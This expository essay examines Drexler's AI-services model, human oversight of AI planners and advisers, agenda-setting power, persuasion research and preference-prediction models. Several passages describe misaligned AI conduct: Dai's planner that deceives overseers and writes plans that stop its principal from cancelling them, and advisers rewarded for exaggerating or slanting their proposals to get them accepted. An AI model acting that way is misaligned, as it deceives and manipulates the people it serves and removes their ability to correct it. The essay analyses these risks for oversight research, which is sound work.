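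None of these parts has the job of improving itself or of bringing about some preferred state of the world. Drexler adds that developers select each part for how well it does its own task, and that strong selection should remove any other behaviour because it wastes resources. But selection removes only behaviour that lowers a part's score. A generator that has learned to exploit an error in the simulator wastes nothing and scores well, so selection would favour it even though its bridges are worse. It would be a bad service, though it would not have an end of its own in the sense used here. A rival service with a different simulator might reveal the problem.

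The council still has to say what it wants, answer questions and choose a design. Drexler would reduce the number of questions by using models that predict what people would approve of. The service would include standard features by default, drop options with predictably bad side effects, and ask about the rest. The council would not need to mention, for example, that the bridge must bear the weight of a school party. Once the bridge opened, other services would monitor it for failures and unexpected effects, so the council would not have to.

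### Dividing up a cure for cancer

People often worry more about broad aims than about small projects like a footbridge. Drexler discusses an example from the AI researcher Nate Soares, who imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction does not rule out stealing resources, covering the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on.

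Drexler replies that it is hard to see why developers would have one system learn the whole of biomedical research as a single task. Even one new diagnostic test draws on many separate areas of expertise. He lists the kinds of work involved and picks out some that call for strong human oversight:

| Part of the work | What AI systems could do | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory science | Develop techniques, model biological systems, carry out experiments | Nothing that Drexler singles out |
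| Research management | Coordinate projects and compare proposals by merit, cost and benefit | Oversight of how resources are invested |
| Experiments on living subjects | Describe a proposal's likely consequences for people | Oversight, which laws and institutional rules often require |
| Treatment | Advise patients and physicians | The patients' and physicians' own judgements |
| Public supervision | Point out what is likely to concern people | The roles of regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups |

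On this account, each service has a limited job and people judge the likely consequences of particular proposals, so nobody has to write down what is good for people in general. Drexler compares this to machine translation, where programs learned to translate well although nobody gave them a formal definition of a good translation. A plan to kidnap test subjects would have to get past the services that criticise proposals and the people who oversee experiments.

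Drexler says human oversight in medicine "is not optional (it is part of the task)". An agent with its own ends would therefore save an ethics committee time only by bypassing it. But automated laboratories could produce many more proposals than the committee can read. Drexler would use AI to explain what each proposal means for people and to direct the committee's attention to the ones that matter. He does not estimate how much time this would save. If the number of proposals grew a hundredfold, the AI would have to clear 99 out of 100 without the committee to keep the committee's workload the same, and the committee would be unlikely to see the AI's mistakes.

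### Tactical and strategic decisions

Drexler expects the need for speed to determine which decisions people hand over to AI systems. In what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, anyone who waits for a person to decide may lose. Strategic decisions concern broad plans that extend over time. They are less urgent, their stakes are higher and their criteria may be unclear, so people have both the time and a good reason to consider the alternatives that AI systems suggest.

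A strategy that people choose slowly can still provide for a fast response. For example, the United States has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy includes an overwhelming counterstrike at very short notice. People can also approve a strategy that leaves wide flexibility for extraordinary circumstances. In an emergency, a leader could make a "quick, gut choice" from a list of good options. Drexler thinks that events would rarely require an entirely new strategy sooner than people could choose one this way, especially if leaders had already had excellent advice. He concludes that handing AI systems higher and higher decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. He also concludes that senior decision-makers will keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

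This deals with the speed of each decision, but the attention argument is also about the number of decisions. A health minister may have a week to choose between two screening programmes, but she will struggle if she faces 40 other choices of the same size that week. Planning services can help by settling the details. If a plan has ten main steps, each with ten parts, and each part involves ten smaller jobs, that makes 1,110 decisions. A minister who decides only on the main steps makes ten of them, or fewer than one in a hundred.

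Small decisions can also add up to a large one, as when a year of price changes turns a shop for local families into a shop for tourists. A planner would have to notice where its small decisions were leading and raise this with the owner, but Drexler's distinction provides no rule for when to do so.

### Dangerous steps inside a plan

A person who looks only at the main steps of a plan may miss something dangerous in the details. Wei Dai and Rohin Shah debated this under Shah's summary of Drexler's report. Dai asked why someone could not build an AGI agent out of services by connecting a planner to a program that carries out plans and giving it internet access.

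Shah first answered that a combination of bounded services would not aim at anything long-term. A plan maker that works for an hour and an executor that carries out the next step could together handle long tasks, but he did not think they would have *convergent instrumental subgoals*. These are subgoals that help with a wide range of long-term goals, such as gathering resources or stopping anyone from switching the system off.

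Dai replied that limiting the planner's time does not make its plan safe. If someone asked it to cure cancer, it could spend its hour on a plan that would cause human extinction and deceive the people who might prevent it. A human reader could reject the plan, but someone who wanted a powerful system as quickly as possible might remove whatever made the plans suitable for human readers and have the planner write for machines instead.

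Shah conceded that the dangerous subgoals would now be "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. He felt that this made them easier to deal with, but at first could not really say why. Later in the discussion he gave the partial reason that people can inspect a written plan, or use an approval model to check that it has the right goal. An opaque agent that maximises a fixed goal gives them no plan to inspect and will not let them change the goal. He could also imagine such checks becoming normal practice if they were easy enough, since builders would gain little by skipping them. He agreed that none of this clearly solved any major problem, and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough that everyone should accept Drexler's position.

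The builder in Dai's example may be an ordinary person. Reading plans takes time, and people already cut back on reviewing when they have too much to read, as they did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

A principal may still be able to cancel a plan after the human check is removed, so removing the check does not by itself give the system an end of its own. But a plan can include steps that prevent her from canceling it, such as moving the project to computers she doesn't control. Services that faithfully carried out those steps would behave like an agent with its own end, even if none of them had one. A principal with little time could therefore ask her reviewing services to look above all for steps that would make the plan hard to stop.

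Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), makes inspection part of the arrangement. Several models propose plans, most of which people never use, and other models criticise and compare them. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while monitors report what happens so that the plan can change. Large, capable models could fill any of these roles, provided the roles stay separate. The systems carrying out a plan must be able to interpret it, so it cannot remain hidden inside the model that wrote it. Drexler says, with caveats, that people may be able to interpret it too, and he considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection.

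One commenter objected that Drexler's arrangement would be slow because it had so many human components. Another replied that AI models could do the evaluating, though running them might take 10 to 20 times as much hardware, and that people could not check terabytes of machine instructions anyway. The first commenter had thought the system would have to ask actual people about each decision, and dropped the objection. The fast version of the arrangement saves human attention by letting models of human preferences do much of the checking, so its safety depends on how accurate those models are.

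In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler still leaves the choice among plans to people, while AI advisers point out problems and explain the trade-offs. He also claims there that bounded tasks do not produce convergent instrumental subgoals, but Dai's objection applies to this claim too. A plan to cure cancer in ten years has a deadline, but ten years is long enough for deception or seizing resources to be useful.

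### The service that combines the others

Something also has to decide which service does what. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argues that an overseer able to combine services for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning ability. He thinks it would probably also need very long *episodes*, the stretches of activity that training treats as units. A translation program's episode might be one document, but an overseer carrying out and monitoring a complex plan might need one that lasts for months. Ngo accepts that training can keep many services focused on short, limited jobs, but he is much less sure that this would work for the overseer. If the overseer did pursue a goal, it could use all the other services to achieve it.

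Ngo guesses that Drexler would say the overseer can itself consist of bounded services. One could draft the plan, another could assign the jobs, and a third could compare the results with the plan. They would then disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with an undivided one. Ngo doubts it, because many complex tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it often. He does not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. He does not object to AI systems having parts, but he thinks that if people have to specify the parts and their connections, or even just understand them, the system will lose to one that has learned its own structure.

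Researchers could test this by giving the same long projects both to a single planner that stays in charge throughout and to a series of planners that each work for an hour and leave notes for the next. If the single planner's advantage grows as projects get longer, people will have a reason to use it, as Ngo expects. If good notes remove most of that advantage, the result will support Drexler's likely answer. Researchers would also have to cancel some projects halfway through to see whether the single planner stops. It may drop a goal when told to, even after months of work, so Ngo could be right that it performs better even if it still takes its goals from people.

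### AI planners that direct other AI systems

Companies already run systems in which one model plans the work and assigns it to others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one that answers research questions. A lead agent divides the user's question into parts and gives each to a subagent, which searches for information. The lead agent then combines the findings and decides whether to search further. Another agent adds citations. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, as subagents, the system did 90 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's own test. It also processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat.

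The user asks the question and reads the answer, and the lead agent decides nearly everything in between. For this kind of job, a planning service already supplies most of the direction. Early on, it failed mostly at dividing up the work. Some versions launched 50 subagents to answer a simple question or kept looking for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

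Anthropic's engineers responded by telling the lead agent how much effort to put into different questions and how to describe a subagent's job. These instructions were human direction, but the engineers could write them once and use them for every later question, much as Gustafson's larger problems did not need a longer start-up. Human testers also found that the agents tended to choose web pages written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic papers, a fault the automated tests had missed.

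Anthropic found that the system was less suited to work whose parts depend heavily on one another, including most programming, because the agents were not yet good at coordinating while they worked. This gives Ngo's doubts some support, at least for the models of mid-2025. A year later, agents did most of the work of translating Sumner's program, though he had to stop them from interfering with one another.

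In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because Claudius gave discounts to employees who asked for them. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave Claudius better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set targets and decided on requests to treat customers leniently.

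Discounts fell by about 80 per cent under the new manager, Seymour Cash. But it approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop money. The two agents sometimes talked through the night about "eternal transcendence". The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thought this might have been despite Seymour Cash. Training had made both agents eager to help whoever they were dealing with, so Seymour Cash was poorly placed to correct that weakness in Claudius. Drexler's arrangement calls for critics that are independent of the planner, and Seymour Cash does not seem to have been independent enough.

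A simple routine helped more. Anthropic had Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them to customers. People still had to stock the shop and get the agents out of awkward situations. For example, when an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, the agents were willing to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The agents already had the goal of making a profit, but they needed someone to check the contract against the law, which a legal advisory service could have done.

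## Whether choosing among AI proposals keeps the goals human

Most of the planning services described so far propose options and leave the final choice to a person. Drexler's case for leaving strategic decisions to people relies on this, even when a leader has time only for a "gut choice" among the options.

Drexler would have advisers compare options by Pareto criteria, which rule out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose a hospital can cut its waiting times by 10 days for £2 million, by 14 days for £3 million, or by 9 days for £3 million. The adviser drops the third plan and lets the manager decide whether four more days are worth another £1 million. Drexler prefers this to giving the system a formula for the manager's preferences, because people's preferences may not be consistent enough to fit one.

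If the options all serve the manager's aims about equally well, she can safely choose by gut feeling, but then most of the work of serving those aims went into drawing up the list. If the options differ in ways she cares about, such as by four days of waiting and a million pounds, she needs time to think. A real hospital might also have 50 plans that pass the Pareto test. An adviser that shows her only three can describe each one accurately and still leave out the one she would have liked best.

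### Advice that aims at results

An adviser may also have a reason to describe the options inaccurately. Drexler considers this in section 25 of his report, which is about AI systems that advise people on how to reach their goals. Let *V* be the value of the result if the client follows the advice, *V*<sub>0</sub> the value if she ignores it, and *q* the probability that she follows it. The expected result of giving the advice is

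*qV* + (1 − *q*)*V*<sub>0</sub>

Suppose an AI adviser proposes a plan worth 10 to its client, and carrying on as before is worth 4. If an honest description persuades her half the time, the expected result is 7. If an exaggerated description persuades her 90 per cent of the time, it is 9.4. Developers who train an adviser to get the best results therefore reward it for exaggerating, even when the plan is good for the client. Drexler expects such an adviser to distort, at least, its estimates of costs, benefits and risks. If the adviser has also misjudged what the plan is worth to her, the exaggeration takes away her best chance of noticing.

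Developers could instead score the advice on the result it would produce if the client accepted it. The score is then just *V*, which is 10 for both descriptions, because the value of that result does not depend on how likely the client is to accept. The adviser therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler does not claim that the argument is new.

The argument works only if the people who accept the advice would do as well with it as anyone else. Suppose an adviser recommends an exercise programme after surgery, and its developers score it on the average recovery of the patients who follow the programme. The adviser could raise that average by discouraging the frailest patients, who would recover least, which would give it a reason to influence people's choices. The developers would do better to estimate how the programme would affect any given patient, for example from a randomised trial.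 They would also have to reward accurate descriptions, since this way of scoring would neither reward nor penalise exaggeration.

Drexler warns that competition may favour AI systems that give appealing advice, because developers who measure success by demand will tend to produce it. He thinks the most appealing advice will often be harmful, much as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. He expects the main problem to be people who use AI to deceive others for profit or power. He also thinks effective countermeasures would need AI systems that influence large audiences, so people would have to trust whoever ran those systems.

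### Control over what goes on the list

An honest adviser can still steer a decision by choosing what to propose. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied this power in local votes on public spending. In their model, only an official, such as a school superintendent, can propose a budget, and the official wants to spend as much as possible. Voters can either accept the proposal or fall back on an amount fixed by law.

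Suppose a typical voter wants a $10 million school budget and dislikes a shortfall as much as an equal excess. If the fallback is $8 million, she will accept anything up to $12 million. If the fallback is nothing, she will accept up to $20 million, because the alternative is no schools. The worse the fallback, the more the official can get. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without their approval, since rejecting the proposal would then do less damage.

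A version with one person and one adviser shows how this might apply to AI. A mayor wants the district's clinic in her village square. The present clinic is 4 km east along the main road. Her AI adviser gives its highest ranking to a site 3 km east, perhaps because its developers trained it to give great weight to ambulance times. The adviser proposes only that site, and the mayor accepts because 3 km is better than 4. She chose freely and got a closer clinic, but it is at the site the adviser ranked highest.

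A better fallback would help her. If the present clinic were 2 km to the east, she would turn down the new site and stay where she was. A rival adviser would help more, depending on what it favoured:

| What the mayor has besides the first adviser | Where the clinic goes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 km east |
| A copy of the same adviser | 3 km east |
| An adviser that favours a site 1 km east | 1 km east |
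| An adviser that favours a site 3 km west | The square, as each offers a nearer site than the other |
| The power to have any site she names assessed honestly | The square, if she thinks to ask |

Rejecting the proposal and asking for another is less reliable than naming a site. It works only if she can put up with the present clinic in the meantime and if the adviser then has to propose a nearer site.

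Drexler's way of scoring advice would help in some cases. Suppose the present clinic were 2 km to the west. An adviser aiming to influence the outcome would propose a site just under 2 km to the east, which the mayor would accept. An adviser scored only on how good its plan would be if she accepted it would still propose 3 km, and she would refuse. But if the present clinic were 4 km away, both advisers would propose 3 km and she would accept. Conditional scoring stops the adviser from adapting its proposals to what she will accept, but it does not correct a wrong idea of what a good clinic is.

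The principal may also be an organisation whose members disagree. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, modelled a legislature in which one member can make a series of proposals, each put to a vote against the outcome of the previous vote. Under a condition that holds for many kinds of decision, including how to divide money, that member gets the outcome she likes best, whatever the starting point.

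Suppose three department heads have budgets of 30 each, and an adviser favours a project of its own that has nothing. A majority decides each vote:

| Vote | Department A | Department B | Department C | Adviser's project | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 | A and B |
| 2 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 | A and C |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 | B and C |

The department heads in this example think only about the next vote, but Ali and colleagues prove their result for voters who look ahead. The trick would not work on a single person with settled preferences, because she would accept a proposal only if it left her better off than the last one she accepted. A board that votes on an AI adviser's proposals one at a time therefore has more reason than a sole owner to worry about the order in which they come.

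Someone short of time may not even know which way a proposal leans. Lupia (1992) modelled voters in this position. They are unsure what the proposer wants and know the status quo better than the alternative, but they may see credible endorsements. An endorsement can save a lot of reading. If the mayor knows that the village nurses also want the clinic nearby, she could learn more in a minute from their opposition to the new site than in an hour from the adviser's report.

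### The right to decide and the time to decide

The mayor knew what she wanted and understood the proposal, but many principals will have neither the time nor the information to judge an adviser's proposals. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the senior executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose.

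In their model, a principal and a subordinate each try to find out what the possible projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, since picking a project blindly could turn out much worse. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate's view therefore prevails with probability

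(1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose an AI adviser takes the subordinate's place and is informed nine times out of ten, while the manager has time to look properly into 16 decisions a month. If the adviser brings her 20 decisions a month, she is informed about 80 per cent of them, but if it brings her 320, that falls to 5 per cent.

| What happens | 20 decisions a month | 320 decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| The manager is informed and chooses | 80% (16) | 5% (16) |
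| The adviser's view prevails | 18% (about 4) | 85.5% (about 274) |
| Neither is informed, so nothing happens | 2% (fewer than 1) | 9.5% (about 30) |

In both cases, she has the right to make every decision and actually makes 16 of them. She now also approves about 270 that reflect the adviser's view.

In this model she is right to approve them. Even if the adviser's favourite project is worth on average only a tenth as much to her as her own favourite, she gets more than twice as much from 320 decisions as from 20. This depends on Aghion and Tirole's assumption that the adviser's proposals do her some good on average. If a few of the 274 were disastrous, she might do better to reject everything she hadn't read.

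Aghion and Tirole also explain why a company might accept an overloaded manager. A subordinate who expects her to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, so her lack of time encourages his initiative. This argument is weaker for AI services, which presumably search just as hard when a person may reject the result. The manager still gains from getting more done, but she doesn't have to give up control to keep an AI service motivated.

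Urgency also gives a subordinate more real authority, because the superior has less time to investigate. An adviser therefore has the most influence over the outcome in an emergency, which is when Drexler would let a leader make a gut choice.

These models describe voters, legislators and employees, so applying them to AI is only an illustration. An AI adviser may not favour any project, and its errors may not be biased in any direction. The probabilities in the table are also invented. Experiments can show how people treat advice from AI systems.

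### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI assistant that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. According to Kyle Orland's report for Ars Technica, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted the assistant's faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time.

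One of the three experiments is relevant to gut choices because it put people under time pressure. Correct AI advice offset some of the harm that haste did to people's answers, but wrong advice made their answers worse whether or not they were in a hurry. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their scores but did not remove the effect. Shaw and Nave also found that using the AI made people more confident, even after it had led them into errors. People who choose quickly with an AI's help may therefore have little sense of whether they have chosen well.

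A person choosing among AI proposals also needs to be able to say that she doesn't know yet, or that none of them will do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. When they had AI advice, almost nobody declined, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers for wrong ones. Paying people for accuracy partly restored their willingness to decline, which suggests that they could still judge for themselves but had stopped trying.

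Puzzles and quizzes have right answers, and the researchers gave far more bad advice than a decent adviser would. Deferring to an adviser that is nearly always right is sensible. People may also defer less when the question is what they want. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, but also that AI advice can sway moral judgements even when it is inconsistent. It also describes earlier work which found that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A manager who sees her favourite plan at the top of the list may not notice that the adviser recommends it for a bad reason, such as an outdated cost estimate.

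A menu of AI proposals also has an order, and often a default that takes effect if nobody replies. A puzzle with one suggested answer can't show how much the order and the default matter, but a manager with 320 decisions to make could easily end up with the first option or the default.

### Persuasion by weight of claims

The AI in those experiments only had to give an answer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI that tries to change people's minds. In most of the study, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further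 than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did.

The likely reason is how much the AI wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was still persuasive, but its advantage over debaters who had since trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

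The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the number of inaccurate claims. A short limit on each proposal could therefore make it harder to win over a busy principal by quantity alone, as well as saving her reading time. But a short proposal may leave out something she needs to know.

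Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with some participants five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a decision can last longer than the opinion behind it. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Months later, the conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision about giving, but the first donations had already gone to the charity. Likewise, if an adviser talks the mayor into the site 3 km away, she may have second thoughts within the year but still have a clinic there.

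The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger. The results show what an adviser could do if its developers or owners rewarded it for getting its proposals accepted, but not that ordinary advisers behave this way.

### Advice in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what people do with advice outside the laboratory. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025. They say a conversation *disempowers* someone if it leaves her with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really hers, or with actions that don't fit her values. Asking for advice does not by itself count as disempowerment. For example, a patient who follows her doctor's recommendation is not disempowered if it serves what she cares about.

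In one of their examples, someone who wants to protect a forest is too busy to write to the authorities about a plan to clear it, so she asks an AI to draft her comment. If the draft misstates her position and she sends it anyway, she has acted against her own values, although nobody has changed her mind.

Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the study mostly measured the potential for such harm. The most common severe kind, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development. Most of the evidence on how people direct AI agents comes from software, so it may be a poor guide to decisions in which people's values matter more.

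Clear signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in about one conversation in 5,600. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted, and later expressed regret with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret taking advice don't always tell the adviser.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received higher approval than average, but those in which users had visibly acted against their values received lower approval. People seem to like this kind of advice until they notice that it has gone wrong, which is what Drexler feared about advisers that compete for demand.

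Sharma and colleagues then tested whether the kind of model Anthropic uses to score answers during training would favour such advice. They had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to elicit disempowering ones. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. The model therefore neither reflected users' preference for such advice nor counteracted it. The study covers only one company's product, and it examined each conversation separately, so it could not track what people did next.

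### What makes a choice the person's own

One way to tell whether a person controls the outcome is to ask whether it would have been different if she had wanted something else. The mayor with a single adviser fails this test. She would have accepted the site 3 km east of the square whether she wanted the clinic in the square, 1 km east of it or anywhere to the west. The result would have changed only if she had preferred a site more than 3.5 km to the east, in which case the clinic would have stayed where it was.

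It helps if the mayor's wishes shape the list of options before she sees it. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it, because by then they have no time to do anything else. Ten minutes spent telling her adviser at the start that old people must be able to walk to the clinic might help the mayor more than an hour comparing sites that are all too far away.

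Once she has the list, she has to be able to refuse everything on it. To do that, she needs a fallback she can live with and a way to get other options from someone who does not share the first adviser's leanings. A plan that keeps the present clinic open for another year makes refusal easier, as does a rule that nothing goes ahead just because she has not replied. The adviser's developers also have to avoid rewarding it for being liked or having its proposals accepted, or she can't rely on its account of the options.

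She also needs to look closely at some of the decisions, and it matters which ones. Suppose the manager with 320 decisions picks her 16 at random, and can recognise a proposal slanted away from what she wants when she studies it. If one proposal in ten is slanted, she has about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one in a month. If only one in a hundred is, her chance is about 15 per cent. Quick random checks can therefore reveal a steady bias, but she will probably miss a rare and serious departure from her goals. She would do better to read every proposal that would be hard to reverse and sample the rest.

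Her findings are useful only if she can act on them by changing the adviser's instructions or replacing the adviser. An agent with its own goals would fail the test even if she read everything, because it would keep pursuing those goals when she wanted something different.

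## Predicting a person's preferences instead of asking

The manager with 320 decisions a month had time to look properly into 16 of them. A system could spare her the rest by predicting her answers from what she and other people have said and done before. If the predictions were good, the work would follow her wishes without needing her attention. That depends on how well a model can tell one person's preferences from another's, what the system does when it is unsure, and whether she has a preference before anyone asks.

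### Models of approval and concern

Drexler would start with what people in general approve of. Following a suggestion by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he notes that much of what people write describes what someone did and what others thought of it. An approval model could therefore learn from news, history, fiction, court records, advice columns and sitcoms. Developers could also invite the public to invent cases that fool the model, then train it on its mistakes. The model would serve as a *prior*, a starting assumption that a particular person's instructions can correct.

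The same model can help decide what to ask. The service that designs the council's footbridge would settle the obvious requirements without asking. It may not know which shape of bolt the council prefers, but it can be almost certain that nobody minds, so it picks one. If the cheapest route means felling an old oak, it may be unable to tell whether the council would agree but confident that the council would want to know, in which case it should ask.

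Drexler describes this as expecting concern while being uncertain about approval. He thinks an imperfect model of approval should contain a more reliable model of concern. This is plausible because people on both sides of a quarrel over a tree show that it matters to them.

He would also have systems learn from everyone's answers, so that when one user corrects a copy of the system, other users don't have to make the same correction. This works as long as the other users want the same thing. He accepts that approval may be fairly easy to model for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

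### Acting on predicted approval or inferred reward

In Drexler's scheme, approval models guide and limit services built for other tasks. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that uses predicted approval to choose everything it does. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that picks the action its operator would approve of most "upon reflection".

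An approval-directed agent predicts its operator's opinion of an action, whereas a goal-directed agent scores the results. An approval-directed chess program would play the moves that its operator would think good, even if a stronger move looked bad to her. Its play could therefore be no better than its own skill or hers, whichever was lower. Christiano thought this loss of performance was often worth accepting because mistakes would do less harm. If the operator rated actions carelessly, the agent would do careless work, but it would not pursue a wrong goal with all its ability. Consulting her is also an action, so the agent asks whenever it predicts that she would rate asking above going ahead.

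The ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. If the operator gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has a 99 per cent chance of the top rating, so the agent drives across.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the method Shah found hard to classify, is a game between a human and a robot who both receive the human's reward (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Only the human knows what the reward depends on, and the robot has to infer it from what she does. The shared reward therefore gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without either being told to.

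In one example, the human and the robot make office supplies. With *p* paperclips and *q* staples, the reward is

*θp* + (1 − *θ*)*q*

where *θ* is the weight she gives to paperclips. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so she likes paperclips very slightly more. If she just makes what she likes best, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 and ends up about 3.2 better off.

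So a machine that only watches people's ordinary behavior can miss what they would have deliberately shown it. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger versions of the game, in which the human again taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. Their method also drops the assumption that she always acts rationally, but she still has to spend some time teaching.

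| Design | What it maximises | When it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Performance on a bounded task, within limits set by predicted approval | When people would probably care and their approval is uncertain |
| Approval-directed agent | The operator's predicted rating of each action | When she would rate asking above acting |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The person's actual reward, which the machine has to infer | When the answer should improve its later actions by more than the question costs |

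### When a guess costs less than a question

Suppose a company's travel assistant has to guess whether an employee would accept a flight at six in the morning. A wrong guess wastes a £500 ticket, and a question costs £5 of her attention. If the assistant is 90 per cent sure, guessing loses £50 on average, so it should ask. If it is 99.5 per cent sure, guessing loses only £2.50, so it should guess. In general, if *p* is the probability that the guess is right, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a question, it should ask when

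(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

At these prices, the two costs are equal when *p* is 99 per cent. In Drexler's scheme, the model of concern estimates *L*, and uncertainty about approval corresponds to 1 − *p*.

An assistant that follows the rule perfectly will still make mistakes. If it makes 1,000 such guesses a day at 99.5 per cent confidence, it will buy about five unusable tickets, at a cost of £2,500. Asking every time would have cost £5,000, so guessing saves the company money. But if the assistant is right only 97 per cent of the time, it will waste about 30 tickets and lose £15,000, three times the cost of asking. The rule therefore works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

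The burden of answering questions also depends on who answers them. A thousand employees can each spare a few minutes, but one travel manager answering a thousand questions a day, at six minutes each, would need 100 hours. If she has one hour, she can answer ten, so the assistant should ask her about the choices where guessing has the largest expected loss.

Guessing makes more sense when mistakes are easy to fix. If the employee can change her ticket for £20, the assistant needs to be only 75 per cent sure. The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. But somebody has to notice the mistake before it can be corrected, and that takes review time.

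One answer may settle many later choices. Suppose an assistant is 95 per cent sure that an employee likes aisle seats, the wrong seat costs her £10 in discomfort, and a question costs £5. For a single flight, a guess loses 50p on average, so the assistant should guess. Over 20 flights, the same guess would lose £10 on average, so it should ask her once.

### How well models predict one person

Researchers have tested such predictions with *digital twins*, language models that receive a lot of information about a real person and then answer new questions as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model people's answers to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and habits of thought. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from sharing misinformation to hiring by algorithm, and compared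 each person's answers with the twin's.

The table shows the average gap between people's answers and their twins' answers, converted to a seven-point scale. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

| What the model knew about the person | Average gap, in points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
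| Over 500 answers | 1.51 | 0.20 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 1.60 | 0.08 |
| No model, just random answers | 2.23 | 0.00 |

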